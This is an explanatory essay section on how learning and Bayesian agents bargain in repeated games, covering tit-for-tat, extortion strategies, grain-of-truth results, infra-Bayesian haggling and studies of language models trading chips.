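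Suppose a player and a rival repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The rival plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. This process has only two states, because the rival will either cooperate or defect next, depending on the player's last move. The table shows what three policies are worth to the player at two discount factors.

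| Policy against tit-for-tat | Discount factor 0.6 | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 7.81 | 13.89 |

A player with a discount factor above two-thirds does best by cooperating every time. This is an agreement with the environment, and the player can discover it by trial and error.

The reduction fails if the rival is also learning. A's records from last month then describe a version of B that no longer exists, and the policy A is trying to learn changes as B changes. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual proofs that a learner converges on the best policy no longer apply, even with unlimited data.

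No simple learning rule avoids this problem in general. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule by which players adjust smoothly to each other's current behaviour, without knowing each other's payoffs, leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that add randomness and a memory of two rounds can do better, at least in games with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But reaching an equilibrium of a repeated game does little to determine how much each player gets. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, sufficiently patient players can sustain average payoffs of 3 each, or 4.3 for one and barely more than 1 for the other.

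Learning can go wrong even between agents that want the same thing. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Other chooses first action | Other chooses second action | Other chooses third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Second action | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Third action | 0 | 0 | 4 |

While the other agent is still trying actions at random, the first action yields an average reward of −3.3, the second −4.7 and the third 1.3. Each agent therefore learns to prefer the third action, and they end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

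Agents that learn separately sometimes reach sensible agreements. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a weight and offered a reward to the first team that had enough combined weight and agreed on how to split it. Each agent learned only from its own experience. The agents beat hand-written negotiating programs, and their shares came close to the *Shapley value*, which is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which an agent turns a losing team into a winning one. In a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, for example, any two can form a government, so each has a Shapley value of one-third.

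However, these agents all valued the same reward, and their agreements were binding. Garrido-Merchán also warns that an agent's score with its training partners measures the pair, not the agent. A better test is to pair agents from separate training runs, and the amTFT agents with different norms had trouble when paired this way.

A rival may also exploit A's learning. Garrido-Merchán describes a family of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Press and Dyson published in 2012. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. With the payoffs above, the long-run average payoff of the player using this strategy, the extorter, exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does, whatever the other player does.

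A learner that treats the extorter as part of its environment will find that its best policy is to cooperate every time. It then averages 1.91, while the extorter averages 3.73. The learner's choice is correct against this rival, but it is in the same position as a driver who always reacts in Chicken. If both players use the extorter's strategy, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both average 1.

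### Beliefs that leave room for the rival

Even a rival that learns has a fixed policy, if a policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history, because the rule covers how its behaviour changes as it learns. A could therefore assign probabilities to many such rules, including those of agents that learn, and update the probabilities as it watches B. An agent that does this and then maximises its expected utility is a *Bayesian* agent.

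In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents in an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each agent's prior gives positive probability to the policies that the others actually follow. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a set of policies that is large enough to be interesting and still allows every agent's prior to contain a grain of truth.

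*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which treating a rival as part of the environment works. Each policy on a list cooperates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma until a particular round, or forever, but defects permanently if the other player defects first. An agent that doesn't know which of these policies its rival follows does best to cooperate until the rival seems likely to defect soon, and then defect permanently. That policy is also on the list, so two such agents have accurate enough beliefs about each other to converge on either permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

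If we add tit-for-tat to the list, the example breaks down because the list no longer contains the best reply to the policies on it. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, since an agent that weighs every policy on a list and works out the best reply is usually more complex than any policy on the list. The paperclip system's hypotheses would need to include the staple system, but the staple system's policy depends on hypotheses that must include the paperclip system.

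Reflective oracles offer a solution because they can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals that number, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could ask whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 and 0 equally often, and neither answer is wrong.

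Leike and colleagues prove that the policies a program can compute with such an oracle include every policy computable without one, as well as the best policies of Bayesian agents that are uncertain about the entire set. Two equally powerful agents can therefore each assign positive probability to the other's policy. The 2016 paper concentrated on agents that don't know which game they are playing. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supply the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which Bayesian agents know the game and play it repeatedly, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

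The solution assumes that all the agents use the same oracle, which gives one of many consistent sets of answers. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that proposes a different approach, objects that the choice among these sets is arbitrary and that every agent has to make the same one. Rivals face the same difficulty with a cooperative oracle.

No real program can exactly answer every question put to the oracle. A program can produce successive approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, but we can't tell in general how long this will take.

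A grain of truth may also not be enough if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each is almost certain that it would lose all future rewards if it departed from its own. They never discover their mistake because neither ever departs. Similarly, a staple system convinced that any refusal would lead to its destruction might accept a tiny share of the steel forever.

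The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the game. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this result doesn't imply cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The agents also don't generally learn what would have happened after moves that nobody makes. If A has stopped refusing B's demands, A may never find out whether B would still carry out its threats.

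### Haggling by lowering demands

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* avoids the need for a complete description of the rival. It sets out a procedure for an agent with a finite set of hypotheses about how the other players behave:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits what has happened so far.
2. Among these, find the hypotheses with the highest value, meaning the payoff that the agent could secure if the hypothesis were true.
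3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something happens that the hypothesis rules out. Then return to the first step.

The agent starts with the most favourable hypothesis about its rival, and the value of that hypothesis acts as its opening demand. The agent gives up a hypothesis only when events refute it, so its demands fall over time.

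A hypothesis can specify which moves the rival might make in each situation, given the agent's action, without specifying how the rival chooses among them. One hypothesis might be that B always cooperates if A does, but may do anything if A defects. A then assumes B will make whichever of the allowed moves is worst for A. With the payoffs above, cooperating secures 3 per round and defecting secures only 1, so the hypothesis has a value of 3 and A should cooperate. This worst-case reasoning distinguishes *infra-Bayesian* agents from Bayesian ones, which would need a probability for each of B's possible moves.

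The method avoids the grain-of-truth problem because a simple, partial description of B can be true even if B is far too complex for A to describe fully. A's set of hypotheses also always includes one that says B may do anything. No event can refute this hypothesis, so A always has at least one left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the hypothesis has a value of 1, which A can secure by always defecting.

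One proven result about the procedure is that if any hypothesis in the set is true and has positive prior probability, a sufficiently patient agent's payoff is at least that hypothesis's value, minus an arbitrarily small amount. The agent always follows the most valuable hypothesis that hasn't been refuted, so the one it follows is at least as valuable as the true one. Until events refute the hypothesis it is following, the agent receives roughly the payoff it expects. Each refutation reduces its payoff by only a limited amount, and a finite set allows only finitely many refutations, so these losses become negligible if the agent is patient enough.

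This guarantee covers a single agent's payoff, whatever its rival wants. It does not imply that two bargaining agents will agree. The only hypothesis certain to be true is that the rival may do anything, so the agent may be guaranteed a payoff of no more than 1 per round.

#### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose now that both players haggle. Each starts with the simplest hypothesis worth 5, that the other will always cooperate while it defects. Both defect, and the first round refutes both hypotheses. Each then tries slightly less ambitious ones. For example, it might expect the other to cooperate in three rounds out of four while it defects throughout, which would average 4. At least one player's hypothesis must fail again, because no pattern of play gives the two players more than 6 per round between them, and so the demands keep falling.

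If the players have similar hypotheses, both demands eventually reach 3, the amount each gets from constant cooperation. But the players also have to start cooperating at the same time. If A begins to cooperate while B is still defecting, A's hypothesis fails and A moves on to another.

*Password* hypotheses address this problem, such as the hypothesis that once A has played "cooperate, defect, defect", B will cooperate for as long as A does. While A is playing these moves, the hypothesis is consistent with anything B does, so nothing can refute it. If B happens to complete a password of its own in the same round, both players start to cooperate, neither hypothesis fails, and the cooperation continues indefinitely.

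Neither player has to recognise the other's password or even know that the other has one. The passwords only give the players many chances to start cooperating at the same time. There are 1,024 possible passwords of ten moves, and if the passwords vary enough in length, both players should finish one at the same moment before they run out of passwords. But they might use up too many passwords while their demands are still too high. The post suggests loosening the hypotheses to allow small deviations, in the hope that enough hypotheses survive.

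The outcome depends on how quickly each player lowers its demands. If A has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than B, its demands will fall faster, and the players may settle on a pattern in which A always cooperates and B sometimes defects. If B defects in every fourth round, A averages 2.25 and B averages 3.5. The players must also agree on which rounds B defects in. If A has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand may fall to 1 while B still demands much more. A will then probably adopt the hypothesis that B may do anything, which is simple and irrefutable, and defect forever. B's best response is to defect too, so both get 1.

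This gives designers a reason to build ambitious agents. A designer can expect a better deal by giving an agent slightly more optimistic hypotheses than its rival's, but both sides lose if the gap is too wide. Haggling thus moves part of the commitment race into the choice of priors, which designers make before the agents meet.

#### Two pubs

The post's other main example has two friends who would rather drink together than apart but prefer different pubs. Suppose an evening together is worth 3 to the friend who prefers that pub and 2 to the other, while an evening alone is worth 1 in one's favourite pub and 0 elsewhere. Each friend starts with the hypothesis that the other will join them at their favourite every night, and so demands 3. Both drink alone, so both hypotheses fail and the friends lower their demands. They can get at most 5 between them each evening, so similar friends may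 end up alternating between the pubs, for an average of 2.5 each.

Here a friend can do well by deciding early that the other may do anything. It will then go to its own favourite pub every night, because that guarantees it at least 1. The other friend eventually learns this and joins it. The pessimist then gets its favourite outcome, worth 3 to it and 2 to the other friend, which is on the Pareto frontier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same pessimism led both players to defect forever.

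If the agents give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, they are more likely to settle on simple patterns. Alternating between the pubs, for example, is simpler than visiting one of them in 17 weeks out of 29. This may explain how learners could arrive at a Schelling point without reasoning about which option stands out.

#### What remains to be proved

The post only conjectures that two hagglers in a two-player game will settle either close to the Pareto frontier or in a pattern where one gets only what it can secure alone and the other makes the best reply. In a review, the researcher whose idea the post develops calls the argument "pretty informal" and says it hasn't yet produced even a rigorous conjecture. With three or more players, coalitions can form, and the post gives examples in which the result is inefficient.

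The method also depends on repetition. Hagglers learn from failed demands, so they need enough later rounds to make up for the failures. If A and B divide the steel only once, neither can lower its demand after the first clash.

The proof also requires that under every hypothesis the agent can always get back to where it started. Some rivals make this impossible, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma player who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A haggler facing this rival would defect in the first round to test its most ambitious hypothesis, and could never get more than 1 per round after that. In the steel yard, an opening demand that starts a war would be similarly irreversible.

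The present version can't handle rivals that act randomly, either. If B cooperates 99% of the time and defects at random otherwise, its defections will eventually refute every hypothesis that depends on its cooperation, leaving A with only the hypothesis that B may do anything. The post describes a hoped-for extension that would use statistical tests to decide when a hypothesis has failed. Because of these gaps, haggling is still a research proposal, but it doesn't require the agents to share an oracle, a prior or even a set of hypotheses.

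### How language models bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the 2025 study in which GPT-4o made generous offers, compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, for nine turns in total. The other two could accept or decline each offer, and if both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade.

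Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents each, but the first values red chips at 90 cents and the second values them at 20. If the first player trades a green chip for a red one, the first gains 40 cents and the second gains 30. If the first trades two green chips for one red, the first loses 10 cents and the second gains 80.

The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games in groups of three and kept the value they gained from trading. Each game had two, three or four colours of chip. The researchers repeated each game with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, using the same chips and values. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Some followed simple instructions adapted from those given to people, while others considered several possible offers before choosing one.

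Each Bayesian agent treated its rivals as part of its environment. It assumed they would accept any trade that left them better off, assigned a probability to each set of values they might have, and ruled out any set that conflicted with their decisions. It then made the offer with the highest expected gain. A rival that refused profitable trades to get better offers would mislead such an agent, but the study didn't test this because each group contained only one kind of player.

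The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game. With two colours, they captured 74% of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, and people did significantly better than Gemini. Having the models consider several offers first did not significantly change their results. Two smaller and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, failed to carry out even basic profitable trades.

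The researchers also looked at moves that players later had reason to regret. In one game, a player accepted a trade that left it with too few chips to take a better offer on the next turn. People and language models made more regrettable offers and acceptances than the Bayesian agents did. The Bayesian agents declined more trades, including some they should have accepted. Their lead grew as the researchers added colours, apparently because the other players coped less well with the extra choices.

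These figures don't directly measure how often the players reached the Pareto frontier. The benchmark was the largest total gain, and a division can be Pareto efficient without reaching that total. For example, a player that has spent all its green chips at high prices may have nothing left to offer for the red chips it still wants. Some loss was also likely because the players' values were private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome in such cases while giving everyone a reason to be honest.

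*From Chats to Markets*, the 2026 benchmark, did measure the distance to the frontier, and even the most efficient model it tested seldom came close. The chip-trading results are weak evidence of what current systems can do, because developers have long since replaced the models involved.

Imitating people may be one reason for the inefficiency. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, argue that human negotiators often accept early agreements well below the frontier, and that models trained on their negotiations learn to do the same. Their program generates a division from each side's preferences and fallback, then adjusts it towards Nash's solution. It scored 99.45% on their measure of efficiency for artificial problems, but only 88.67% and 54.24% for two collections of human negotiations. These scores were still 20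 to 60 percentage points higher than those of models without the adjustment.

However, the program acts as a mediator, not a bargainer. It needs information about each side's preferences, which gives A and B the usual reason to lie about them.

Experiments like the chip-trading game provide little evidence about agents whose values really differ. The models' preferences were numbers in their instructions, and copies of the same model played all three parts. Everyone valued green chips equally, so the players had something close to money. Players could refuse any trade, and nobody could seize or destroy another player's chips. The paperclip and staple systems have none of these advantages. The researchers suggest that the models may have made generous offers because they learned from cooperative conversations, and a system that cared only about paperclips might not be as generous.

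Garrido-Merchán raises another problem with studying language models as players. Researchers can test a sample of strategies by giving models different instructions, then work out which are in equilibrium. But nobody has characterised the full range of strategies such agents could use, so an equilibrium found in the sample may not hold once someone writes new instructions.
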